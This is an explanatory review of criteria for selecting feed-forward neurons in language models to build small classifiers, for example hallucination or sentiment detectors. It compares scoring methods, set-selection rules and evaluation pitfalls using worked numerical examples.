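# Selecting Feed-Forward Neurons for a Classification Task: Scoring Criteria, Classifier Accuracy and Generalisation

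## Feed-forward neurons, activation records and the selection problem

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it predicts the next word. Some of these numbers track useful properties, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a word is a verb, or whether the answer the model is about to give is false. A researcher can record the numbers on labelled examples, keep the few that seem most informative and train a small classifier on those alone. Researchers often use the activations of feed-forward neurons, which are the hidden units of the feed-forward block in each layer. Even a fairly small model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons, and the rule for choosing which to keep is called the selection criterion.

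One reason to train a classifier on selected neurons is that it takes less computation than retraining the whole model. *SPIN* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on selected internal values of language models without changing the models' weights. With Flan-T5-XL, it reached 96.12% accuracy on IMDb film reviews, against 96.21% for the best fully retrained model of the time. Other researchers hope to interpret the model, since a person can inspect ten neurons one by one but not ten thousand. Much recent work tries to detect the model's own errors. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons to predict whether an answer was a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer.

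The practice began with single units, and the best-known early case is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), which studied a recurrent network, a type of model that preceded the transformer. A threshold on one unit classified 92.30% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) searched for neurons systematically. They used a supervised method to rank neurons by relevance to a task, then switched off the top ones and measured how much the network's performance fell. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier using 400 of the 9,984 neurons in BERT, an early transformer, tagged parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% for the full set.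 They used "neuron" to mean any single dimension of a layer's output rather than a hidden unit, so their results apply only loosely to feed-forward neurons.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately.

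The older feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. Most recent models use a gated version with three matrices, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. For an input vector x, the hidden values are

z = φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

W_gate and W_up each produce one number per hidden unit. The function φ leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and moves most negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Shazeer found that gating lowered prediction error on held-out text (log-perplexity fell from 1.677 to 1.633 with the best variant) but had no explanation for the improvement.

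A third matrix, W_down, carries the hidden values back to the width of the residual stream. If w_j stands for column j of that matrix, the multiplication comes apart into a sum:

FF(x) = W_down z = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_m w_m

This sum makes it reasonable to speak of individual neurons. Neuron j has an output vector w_j, which is fixed after training, and a value z_j, which changes with every token. The neuron can only add or subtract some multiple of w_j. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the same structure as a memory, in which the input weights act as keys and the output vectors as the stored contents.

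According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 models normalise vectors both before and after each block, and the depth calculations in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) confirm that this includes the feed-forward output. The normalisation rescales the whole sum, so the output is still a sum of one term per neuron, but each neuron adds a rescaled copy of z_j w_j to the residual stream.

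Hidden units are more natural candidates for selection than the coordinates of the block's output, even though the output is shorter and carries the result, because φ acts on each hidden unit separately. The output is added to the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hidden values with block outputs on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of components that preserves the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and needed about a hundred times fewer components with hidden values than with block outputs. With a better attribution method, some 200 neurons were nearly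 enough. By this measure, neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's vectors as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by a different method. Both results weaken the older view that single neurons mix too many meanings to be worth selecting, but neither shows that a given task has its own neurons.

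### The activation record

Selecting neurons requires an activation record, a table with one row per example and one column per neuron. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 hidden units, so its table has 348,160 columns. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, recorded this model on sets of 2,000 questions. A full table for one set would hold nearly 700 million numbers, with 174 columns for every row. With so many more columns than rows, some neurons will separate the classes by chance. Others will separate them because of a side feature of the dataset, such as the length of the questions. Both kinds are spurious neurons, and excluding them is most of the difficulty in selection.

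Two decisions come before any scoring. One is how to summarise a neuron's activity, since it takes a new value at every token and the table has room for only one. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) read the neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In a chat model, this token belongs to the template that follows the question. This method takes a single pass through the model and can be used to predict an error before the model makes it. Gao and colleagues use the tokens of the answer instead. They have another model, GPT-4o, mark the tokens that carry the factual claim, then average each neuron's values over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They reason that a falsehood sits in a name or a date, and that filler such as "The answer is" would dilute the signal. Their method requires an extra model call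 for every answer. Jiao and colleagues pool over the whole text and treat the pooling method as another setting to tune.

The other decision is what to write in the cell. The plain choice is the neuron's value. Gao and colleagues object that a neuron with a large value may still add almost nothing to the residual stream if its output vector is short. They record a contribution score, CETT, which compares the length of what the neuron adds with the length of the block's whole output:

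CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖FF(x)‖ = |z_j| · ‖w_j‖ / ‖FF(x)‖

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from research on faster computation. A neuron with value 0.5 and an output vector of length 2, in a block whose output has length 10, scores 0.5 × 2 / 10 = 0.1. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) computed this ratio for a group of neurons together, to measure how much of a block's output is lost when every neuron with a small output is skipped. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 70% of the neurons could be skipped at a CETT of 0.2, and task performance fell by about 1%.

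The neuron scores in a layer add up to at least one, and possibly far more, because the neurons' output vectors can point in opposing directions and cancel. A neuron's score is therefore not strictly its fraction of the information flow, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way. The score also drops the sign of z_j, so a neuron that adds its vector on false answers and subtracts it by the same amount on true ones would look useless. Derogar Odolou and colleagues keep the sign in the features they give their classifier.

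Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested the effect of these decisions on four language models that answered medical questions. They compared the full contribution score with a raw value that was only the gate half of the formula, φ(W_gate x). The AUROC for detecting false answers differed by about 0.005 at most, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the top 50 neurons by raw value and the top 50 by contribution had only one to four neurons in common, depending on the model. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since the raw value leaves out W_up. However, moving from the prompt to the first generated token had a similar effect. AUROC shifted by 0.02 or less, while the two top-50 lists shared about three neurons at best. A list of "the neurons for hallucination" therefore depends heavily on decisions made before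 applying the selection criterion, even where the classifier's score does not.

### From labels to a tested classifier

The rest of the work follows a fairly standard order. The researcher labels the examples, records the neurons' activations, scores each neuron, keeps those with the highest scores, trains a downstream classifier on them and tests it on held-out data. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

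How the training examples are labelled affects which neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept the question only if the model was right all ten times or wrong all ten times, until they had 1,000 of each. Cavus and colleagues applied the same filter. It removes lucky guesses, but it also removes every question the model answers inconsistently, so only the clearest cases are used for selection. Gao and colleagues compensated for this in testing by sampling a single answer per question. They also split each training response into two rows, one for the answer tokens and one for the rest, and labelled only the answer rows of false responses as positive. This labelling does not favour neurons that are active throughout the text or on any factual claim, whether true or false.

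The neuron budget, k, is the number of neurons that the classifier may use, and it varies widely. Cavus and colleagues ended with nine neurons out of 348,160 in one run, while Derogar Odolou and colleagues kept several thousand, equal to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A small budget is economical, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that it also leaves a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to test what one can read from them) with little capacity to memorise incidental patterns.

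Accuracy, the share of examples that the classifier gets right, is the obvious way to judge the result and often a poor one. In one of the datasets that Vankadaru and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B gave 89 false answers in 4,992. A classifier that called every answer true would score 98.2%. AUROC avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance. To compute it, rank all n examples by score from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the n₁ positives to get R₁. With n₀ negatives,

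AUROC = (R₁ − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁ n₀)

Suppose two false answers score 5 and 3 and three true ones score 4, 2 and 1. The false answers have ranks 5 and 3, so R₁ is 8 and AUROC is (8 − 3)/6, or 0.83. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one false and one true answer.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between the classes. This helps when neuron values drift between models or datasets, and it is why Gao and colleagues switched from accuracy to AUROC when they applied a classifier from a chat-tuned model to the untuned model beneath it. But AUROC can also overstate how well a classifier works with its existing cut-off. Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier on general web questions and tested it on biomedical ones. Its AUROC was 0.809, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.540, barely above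 the 0.5 expected by chance. The ordering carried over to the biomedical questions, but the classifier would have needed a new cut-off before anyone could use it on them.

A sound test also needs separate data for choosing the neurons, training the classifier on them, and measuring the result. Derogar Odolou and colleagues choose neurons on 8,000 examples from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, then train and test on other question sets whose labels never influence the choice. Within CounterFact, they also keep paraphrases of one fact on the same side of every split, since a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising the fact. L1 selection uses the same data to choose the neurons and train the classifier, because a single penalised fit does both by setting most weights to zero. This does no harm as long as the test data are kept out of the fit. Smaller leaks are easy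 to miss. For example, Vankadaru and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer and reported the best one, which makes its score optimistic, though the effect should be small with some 20,000 examples per model.

### What a selected set can show

A good score on held-out data supports only the claim that the chosen neurons predict the label. Readers often also infer that the information lies only in these neurons and that the model uses them to produce its behaviour. Cavus and colleagues treat the three claims as separate findings, which they call detection, localisation and causal effect.

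A neuron can predict the label without affecting the model's answers. Suppose neurons A and B rise and fall together on every example, so they carry the same information about the label, but later layers respond only to B's output vector and not to A's. A criterion that avoids duplicates keeps A and drops B. The classifier works well because A predicts the label perfectly, but changing A does not change the model's answers.

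Each claim needs different evidence. Testing on held-out data shows whether the chosen neurons are predictive. The claim that only these neurons carry the information requires showing that other sets of the same size do clearly worse, or that a classifier fails when the chosen neurons are removed from the record. The claim that the model uses them requires altering their values while it runs and finding that its answers change more than when random neurons are altered. Vankadaru and colleagues detected false medical answers with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, but when they altered the neurons they had selected, they found no reliable advantage over random neurons.

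## How neurons are scored and chosen

A selection criterion consists of a score for each neuron and a rule for selecting neurons from those scores. Most scores measure how well a single neuron's activations separate the classes. They are quick to compute even for hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they don't show whether two high-scoring neurons carry the same information. Other scores come from a classifier fitted to the activations of many neurons at once, and a few use the model's own output.

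### Scoring one neuron at a time

The simplest score is the difference of class means. If m₁ is the average value of neuron j on the positive examples and m₀ its average on the negative ones, the score is

D_j = |m₁ − m₀|

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* lists the difference in mean activation between the classes among the standard scoring criteria and uses it as a quick filter before slower methods. Its weakness is that it depends on the neuron's range. A neuron whose values reach the hundreds can show a difference of 5 by chance, while one that stays between 0 and 1 can never score above 1, even if it separates the classes perfectly.

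Dividing by the spread removes this dependence. The result is Cohen's d:

d_j = (m₁ − m₀) / s_j, where s_j² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations within the two classes, and n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. When d = 1, the class averages are one standard deviation apart. If the classes are equally common and both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, the best single cut-off classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of the examples correctly, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This fraction is 69% when d = 1.

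*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Cohen's d to look for neurons in a vision-language model that respond more to frightening scenes than to neutral ones. Zhou kept the sign, so only neurons with higher values on the frightening scenes could rank high. The absolute value makes more sense for a classifier, which can use differences in either direction. Even so, Cohen's d is low for a neuron whose values are more spread out on one class but have the same average on both. A few extreme values can also inflate the standard deviation s_j and hide a real difference.

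The AUROC of a single neuron avoids the trouble with extreme values because it uses only their order. The researcher treats the neuron's value as if it were a classifier's score and applies the rank formula from the previous section, known as the Mann–Whitney formula. A neuron that is reliably lower on positive examples gets an AUROC near 0, although it is as informative as one near 1. Vankadaru and colleagues therefore fold the score:

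a_j = max(AUROC_j, 1 − AUROC_j)

For Gaussian classes with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), so the folded score and |d| rank neurons identically. The two rankings can differ when the values are skewed, as they often are in feed-forward layers, where φ moves many values close to zero. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on a tenth of the false answers and stays at one resting value on everything else. A false answer then outranks a true one in a tenth of the pairs and ties in the rest, which gives an AUROC of only 0.55. This score places the neuron below many mediocre ones, even though every answer it fires on is false.

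Average precision gives such specialised neurons higher scores. It is computed by ranking the examples from highest value to lowest, finding the share of positives in the list up to and including each positive example, and averaging those shares. The neuron above would score about 0.60 with balanced classes, against 0.50 for chance. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses this score to find neurons that respond to particular concepts. However, only high values on positive examples raise the score, so a neuron whose value drops when the concept is present scores badly. The chance level equals the share of positive examples, so scores from datasets with different class balances are not comparable.

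A threshold gives a score that is easier to read, because it is simply an accuracy. The best-known version comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, who worked with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They first trained a soft prompt for each task. This is a series of artificial tokens, 127 in their case, whose vectors are adjusted until the model does the task well, while the model's own weights stay fixed. They then read each neuron at each of these tokens. The neuron's average value over the training set, t_j, serves as the cut-off, and the score is

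Acc_j = share of validation examples on which "z_j > t_j" agrees with the label

P_j = max(Acc_j, 1 − Acc_j)

Wang and colleagues score each neuron at the best of its 127 positions and average that score over five separately trained prompts. They call the top-scoring neurons "skill neurons". In preliminary tests, scores were much lower when they averaged over the positions or counted only positive associations. Repeating the prompt training five times guards against choosing neurons that suit only one prompt, but not against choosing neurons that respond to an incidental feature of the dataset, which would be present every time.

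The weakness of this score is its cut-off, because the mean separates the classes well only when they are about equally common. A neuron with Gaussian classes and d = 1.5 scores 77% when the classes are the same size. If nine in ten examples are negative, the mean moves close to the centre of the negative class, nearly half the negatives fall on the wrong side, and the neuron's score drops to 59%. Cohen's d and AUROC would not change, apart from sampling error.

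Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, replaced the threshold with the Pearson correlation between the neuron's value and a number attached to each example. That number can be a class label coded as 0 or 1, or a continuous quantity such as the model's loss, so the method works without labels. It covers more tasks than the skill-neuron score, which they say it strictly generalises, but with two classes it is closer to Cohen's d. For equally common classes the correlation is d/√(d² + 4), up to a small correction for sample size, so it ranks neurons in the same order as d. The printed formula takes the largest correlation over the prompt positions before taking absolute values, so a neuron with a correlation of −0.8 at one position and 0.1 at another would score 0.1.

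Most of these scores miss a neuron that is strongly positive on half of the false answers, equally negative on the other half and near zero on true ones. Its class averages are equal and its AUROC is 0.5. Average precision credits only the positive half and comes to about 0.71 with balanced classes. Mutual information picks up both halves. The researcher divides the neuron's values into bins b and compares how often each bin and label y occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

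I_j = Σ_b Σ_y p(b, y) log [ p(b, y) / (p(b) p(y)) ]

The mutual information score is zero when the bins and the label are independent, and with two equally common classes it reaches one bit when the bin determines the label. It can detect patterns that a logistic regression can't use. A logistic regression can only put a weight on the neuron's value, so it gets nothing from the neuron just described. Recording the contribution score would help, since it drops the sign and turns the pattern into a difference of means. Mutual information also depends on the number of bins, and with many bins and few examples every neuron appears to carry some information.

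Zhou's "entropy selector" scores each neuron by its mutual information with the class. It sorts the neuron's values into ten bins and measures how uncertain the class remains once the bin is known. With the classes weighted equally, subtracting that uncertainty from its maximum gives the mutual information. Zhou then divides the result by the maximum and gives it a sign based on whether the pattern favours the target class.

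Other entropy scores use only how often a neuron fires, and researchers apply them mostly to tasks with several classes, such as languages or emotions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, count the tokens of each class c on which a neuron is above zero, divide by the number of tokens in that class to get a firing rate P_c, and compute

H_j = −Σ_c P_c log P_c

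The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that low entropy means a neuron fires mostly for a few classes. That holds for a probability distribution, but a neuron's firing rates across classes do not add up to one. For example, a neuron that fires on 30% of the tokens in angry sentences and 1% of the tokens for each of five other emotions scores 0.59. A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens for all six emotions scores 0.04, so it appears far more selective even though it does not distinguish between them. A neuron that fires on every token scores zero, the best possible score. Dividing each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates corrects this. The neuron that fires mostly for anger then scores 0.64, and the one that fires equally rarely for all six emotions scores 1.79, the maximum for six classes.

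Even the corrected version gives a perfect score to a neuron that fired once in the whole dataset. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a later variant that handles such cases by also using the neuron's highest firing rate. Firing rates also ignore how strongly a neuron fires, and in a gated block, where values can be strongly negative, they ignore the negative half of the range. The paper's own method compares the full distributions of a neuron's values on different groups of languages, and keeps the neuron only if no two groups' distributions overlap by more than a set limit.

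*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler score, a margin, which is the neuron's activity for its preferred emotion minus its activity for the runner-up. A neuron that responds equally to anger and fear and to no other emotion scores zero, although it would help a classifier tell those two emotions from the rest.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues return to the difference of means, but measure it by its effect on the residual stream. Every contribution of neuron j lies along its output vector w_j, so the distance between the average contributions in the two classes reduces to a difference of means times a length. Their NeuroActiSep score is

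R_j = |mean of δ_j on false answers − mean of δ_j on true answers| · ‖w_j‖

The quantity δ_j is the neuron's value minus the gate's input to φ, or z_j − (W_gate x)_j. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also tried subtracting other parts of the gated formula, but chose this version because it gave the best or nearly the best detection in each of three models. The model never adds δ_j w_j to its residual stream, so the score measures a contrast that the researchers construct, only part of which is the neuron's real contribution.

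NeuroActiSep does not divide by the spread of a neuron's values, so it gives higher scores to neurons with long output vectors (large ‖w_j‖) and does not penalise a wide spread. Output length would make no difference to Cohen's d, AUROC, threshold accuracy or correlation, because these stay the same when all of a neuron's values are multiplied by a fixed positive number. For example, a neuron whose class means differ by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 2 and an output vector of length 3, has a NeuroActiSep score of 0.6. A neuron whose class means differ by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and an output vector of length 1, scores only 0.1. But a cut-off on the first neuron would be right about 52% of the time, and a cut-off on the second about 84%.

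The same distinction applies to contribution scores. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) uses the name CETT for the neuron's value times the length of its output vector. Gao and colleagues also divide by the length of the block's output. The length of a neuron's output vector is constant, so multiplying by it cannot change that neuron's AUROC. The length of the block's output varies from token to token, so dividing by it can change the order of the examples, and with it the AUROC. Two studies that rank neurons "by CETT" may therefore be using different scores.

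### Why the best individuals may not make the best set

Suppose we can select two of three neurons to distinguish two equally common classes. Each neuron's values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The class means differ by 1.5 for neurons A and B (d = 1.5) and by only 0.8 for neuron C. Within each class, A and B have a correlation of 0.95, while C is independent of both.

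Scores for single neurons put A and B first. Their AUROC is 0.86 against 0.71 for C, and their threshold accuracy is 77.3% against 65.5%. To see what a pair achieves together, combine the separations d₁ and d₂ with the correlation ρ:

S² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

S is the separation along the best weighted sum of the two neurons, and the best linear classifier has accuracy Φ(S/2). For A and B, S² = (2.25 + 2.25 − 4.275) / 0.0975 = 2.31, so S is 1.52 and accuracy is about 77.6%. For A and C, the correlation is zero and S² = 2.25 + 0.64 = 2.89, so S is 1.70 and accuracy is about 80.2%. Adding C to A raises accuracy by almost three percentage points, while adding B raises it by 0.3, because B has the same signal as A and nearly the same noise.

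With a budget of three, ranking by individual scores selects all three neurons and reaches 80.5%, so the mistake doesn't reduce accuracy. Duplicates matter most when the budget is small relative to the size of the groups of similar neurons.

Scoring neurons individually can also miss one that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose C is replaced by a neuron N that has the same average in both classes but correlates with A at 0.6. N has a d of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so it comes last on every criterion based on averages or ranks, and on mutual information too. Yet S for A and N is 1.5/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.875, which gives an accuracy of 82.6%. N contains part of A's noise and none of its signal, so the classifier can use N to subtract some of the noise from A.

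### Scoring neurons jointly

The direct solution would be to try every subset of size k. A layer of 10,240 neurons has about 52 million pairs and some 3.5 × 10³³ sets of ten, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* nevertheless solves it exactly for small k. Its "optimal sparse probing" uses an algorithm that rules out large groups of subsets at once and proves that the subset it returns is the best. The proof covers only the neurons kept by the initial filter, which selects those with the largest difference of means and would therefore exclude N.

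A method that takes less compute is to train one probe on all the neurons and rank them by the size of their weights. In a logistic regression, the probability of the positive class is σ(b + Σ_j θ_j z_j), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the score is |θ_j|. For the three Gaussian neurons above, the ideal weights are 0.77 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.80 for C. The probe splits weight between A and B, so C gets the largest weight and the top two are C and either A or B, which is a better pair than A and B. However, if only one neuron is selected, the same ranking gives C, the weakest of the three.

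Weights are also hard to compare because they depend on each neuron's scale. If a neuron's values were ten times larger, a weight ten times smaller would give the same predictions, but the neuron would rank lower. The usual remedy is to standardise the inputs first, by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Vankadaru and colleagues do for their probes. Without this step, a penalty on large weights makes the problem worse, because a neuron with small values needs a large weight to have any influence.

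Even with standardised inputs, a neuron's weight can have the opposite sign to the neuron's own correlation with the label. If B separated the classes by 1.3 instead of 1.5, its ideal weight alongside A would be −1.28, even though B would still be higher on positive examples. The classifier would be using B to cancel the noise that A and B share.

Repeated pruning and refitting deals with similar neurons splitting their weight. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls it "adaptive thresholding". The researcher trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, trains a new probe on those alone and repeats this until k neurons remain. With A, B and C, the first round drops A or B. If it drops B, A's weight rises to 1.5 in the refitted probe while C's stays at 0.80, so the next round correctly drops C. However, a neuron dropped early never returns, even if a later round removes the neurons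 that made it redundant.

L1 selection combines the fitting and the pruning in one step. Gao and colleagues minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

where y_i is the label of example i and p_i the predicted probability that it is positive. The first sum is the ordinary logistic loss, and λ sets the price of weight. At the best fit, a neuron has a weight of exactly zero as long as

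|Σ_i x_ij (y_i − p_i)| ≤ λ

where x_ij is neuron j's recorded value on example i. The difference y_i − p_i is the classifier's remaining error on that example. A neuron gets a weight only if it tracks the errors that the other neurons leave behind, so a near-copy of a neuron already in the set usually gets none. Cavus and colleagues concluded from their tests that L1 selection picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons.

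L1 selection does not guarantee the best subset, though. In a least-squares version of the A, B and C example, as λ is lowered from a high value, A and B enter together if they are exactly tied, and C enters later. If A's separation is 1.50 and B's is 1.46, C enters before B. A difference that small is well within sampling error in most datasets, so the neurons selected can depend on chance.

Gao and colleagues further restrict the selection to neurons with positive weights, which raise the predicted probability of a false answer. This suits their plan to suppress these neurons later, but it discards information useful to a classifier, since a neuron that is more active on true answers predicts just as well. The restriction also makes the selection depend on how the labels are coded. The paper's text assigns 1 to the answer tokens of false responses, but its printed equation assigns 1 to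 those of true responses, so anyone who followed the equation would select the opposite group.

Jiao and colleagues fit a separate L1 probe to each layer in their SPIN method. This keeps each fit small, but it means that the penalty can only remove duplicates within a layer. They then divide each weight by the total for its layer,

ŵ_l,i = |w_l,i| / Σ_j |w_l,j|

sort the results from largest to smallest, and keep the fewest neurons whose normalised weights add up to at least a threshold η. If a layer's weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the normalised weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and η = 0.6 would keep the top two. At η = 0.4, the rule kept about 3% of the neurons in each layer, and at η = 0.8 still less than a quarter, because the L1 penalty had already concentrated the weight on a few.

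Normalising gives every layer the same total weight, however accurate its probe is. A layer whose probe does little better than guessing still contributes neurons, provided it has any non-zero weights. It may even contribute more than a layer with a good probe, because reaching η takes more neurons when a faint signal is spread across many of them than when one neuron carries a clear signal. Normalising also doesn't correct for differences in scale between neurons in the same layer.

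### Scores that use the model's output

All the criteria above use only labels and recorded values, so the model's later layers do not affect the ranking. Gradient-based scores measure how much the model's output responds to changes in each neuron. The most direct way to measure this would be to alter every neuron in turn, but Wang and colleagues ruled this out because it would take too much computation. Gradients approximate the result.

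Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, use integrated gradients. They raise a neuron from zero to its actual value in m steps, record the slope of a target quantity F at each step and multiply the average slope by the value:

IG_j = (z_j / m) Σ_k ∂F/∂z_j, with the slope taken at (k/m)z_j for k = 1, …, m

For multiple-choice questions, F is the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones. If F were just the probability of the correct option, a neuron that makes all four options more likely would look helpful. The method sums each neuron's scores over three versions of each question, with the options in different orders, to reduce the influence of lucky guesses. Neurons with the highest totals count as supportive and those with the lowest as inhibitory. Any neuron that is supportive on some questions and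 inhibitory on others gets a score of zero. The selection uses only five questions per task, so peculiarities of those five could easily affect which neurons are chosen.

Integrated gradients are slow because they need a pass through the model for every step. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, found that a single gradient multiplied by the sign of the neuron's value is faster and more accurate. On Llama2-7B, it had a correlation of 0.81 with the effect they measured by changing neurons, against 0.54 for integrated gradients, and took 0.16 seconds instead of 19. One of the classifiers they built from these gradients ranks neurons by how consistently their gradients keep the same sign across training examples, then takes a vote among the top neurons.

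Gradient scores can miss neurons that would help a classifier detect the model's errors. They measure a neuron's effect on a chosen output, such as the probability of an answer, and the model normally has no output for "this answer is false". A neuron could predict errors perfectly and still score zero because no later layer responds to it. Gradient scores are better suited to experiments that alter neurons, where such a neuron would be useless.

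### From scores to a set

Once every neuron has a score, the obvious rule is to rank neurons from all layers in one list and take the top k, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues do. This works best with unitless scores, such as AUROC or Cohen's d. NeuroActiSep scores are lengths in the residual stream, so a layer whose neurons have larger values or longer output vectors can fill most of the list without separating the classes any better. Vankadaru and colleagues avoid comparing scores across layers by ranking only the neurons in the layer where a probe performs best. Their top 50 neurons therefore all come from one layer, and other layers may contain better ones.

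A quota takes a fixed number of neurons from each layer. Jiao and colleagues tested quotas of between 1 and 100 neurons per layer in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, so the smallest set had 48 neurons and the largest 4,800. A quota spreads the set over the model's depth, but it includes the best neurons of poor layers while leaving out good ones elsewhere. As a compromise, *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which looks for neurons tied to particular languages, ranks the neurons of the candidate layers together but can limit how many come from any one layer.

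Tasks with more than two classes have the same problem, because all the selected neurons can end up serving one easy distinction. Wang and colleagues split such tasks into two-way decisions and select an equal number of neurons for each. For a task with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, a set of 100 neurons contains 50 that separate entailment from contradiction and 50 that separate neutral from the other two.

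Some rules favour neurons that score well across different subsets of the data. Derogar Odolou and colleagues divide their 8,000 selection examples into three folds, leave out each fold in turn and take the top k neurons as scored on the other two. A neuron gets one vote each time it makes the list. They rank neurons by votes and break ties by average score, so a neuron near the bottom of all three lists ranks above one that tops two lists and just misses the third. The votes are not independent, since any two of the three rankings share half of their examples. *Neural FOXP2* resamples the data many times. It removes a neuron if its effect has the expected sign in too few of the resamples (the suggested minimum is 90%) and replaces it with the next neuron on the list. Both rules reduce the influence of a few unusual examples, but neither guards against a confound that runs through the whole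 dataset.

Researchers who do not want to depend on one criterion can combine several. The scores have different units, so adding them directly would let the one with the largest numbers dominate. *Neural FOXP2* adds two scores after dividing one of them by its standard deviation. Zhou averages ranks. The four criteria are Cohen's d, mutual information, the distance of the class mean from the overall mean in standard deviations, and the excess rate at which the neuron is among the most active 1% of its layer. For each criterion m, Zhou takes a pool of at least 2,048 top neurons and converts each position into a number r_m from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. A neuron outside the pool also gets 1. The combined score is

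R_j = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

and the neurons with the lowest R_j form the set. This procedure, called a Borda count, prefers general agreement to excellence. A neuron that comes first on one criterion and misses the other three pools gets 0.75, while one in the middle of all four gets 0.5 and ranks ahead of it. That matters because Zhou's criteria agreed very little. The Jaccard overlap between the neurons chosen by any two of them, meaning the number in both sets divided by the number in either, was between 0 and 0.03. For two sets of 256 neurons, 0.03 would mean about 15 in common. The averaged set may thus consist largely of neurons that no single criterion would have put near the top.

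The remaining decision is k, the number of neurons to keep. Many researchers fix it in advance. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* keeps 0.5% of neurons, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues set k to the width of the residual stream so that they can compare their classifier with one trained on the same number of residual-stream values. Fixing k in advance makes comparisons simple, but the chosen value does not depend on how many neurons are informative.

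With a cut-off on the score, the number of neurons kept depends on the data. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) keeps every neuron with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3, provided the difference also passes a significance test corrected for the number of neurons tested. For text written by GPT-4, MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, this rule kept between 238 and 784 neurons, while L1 selection kept between 58 and 74. For text written by Cohere's model, however, it kept only 38, fewer than L1 selection did. A cut-off does not remove duplicates, so A, B and C would all pass this one.

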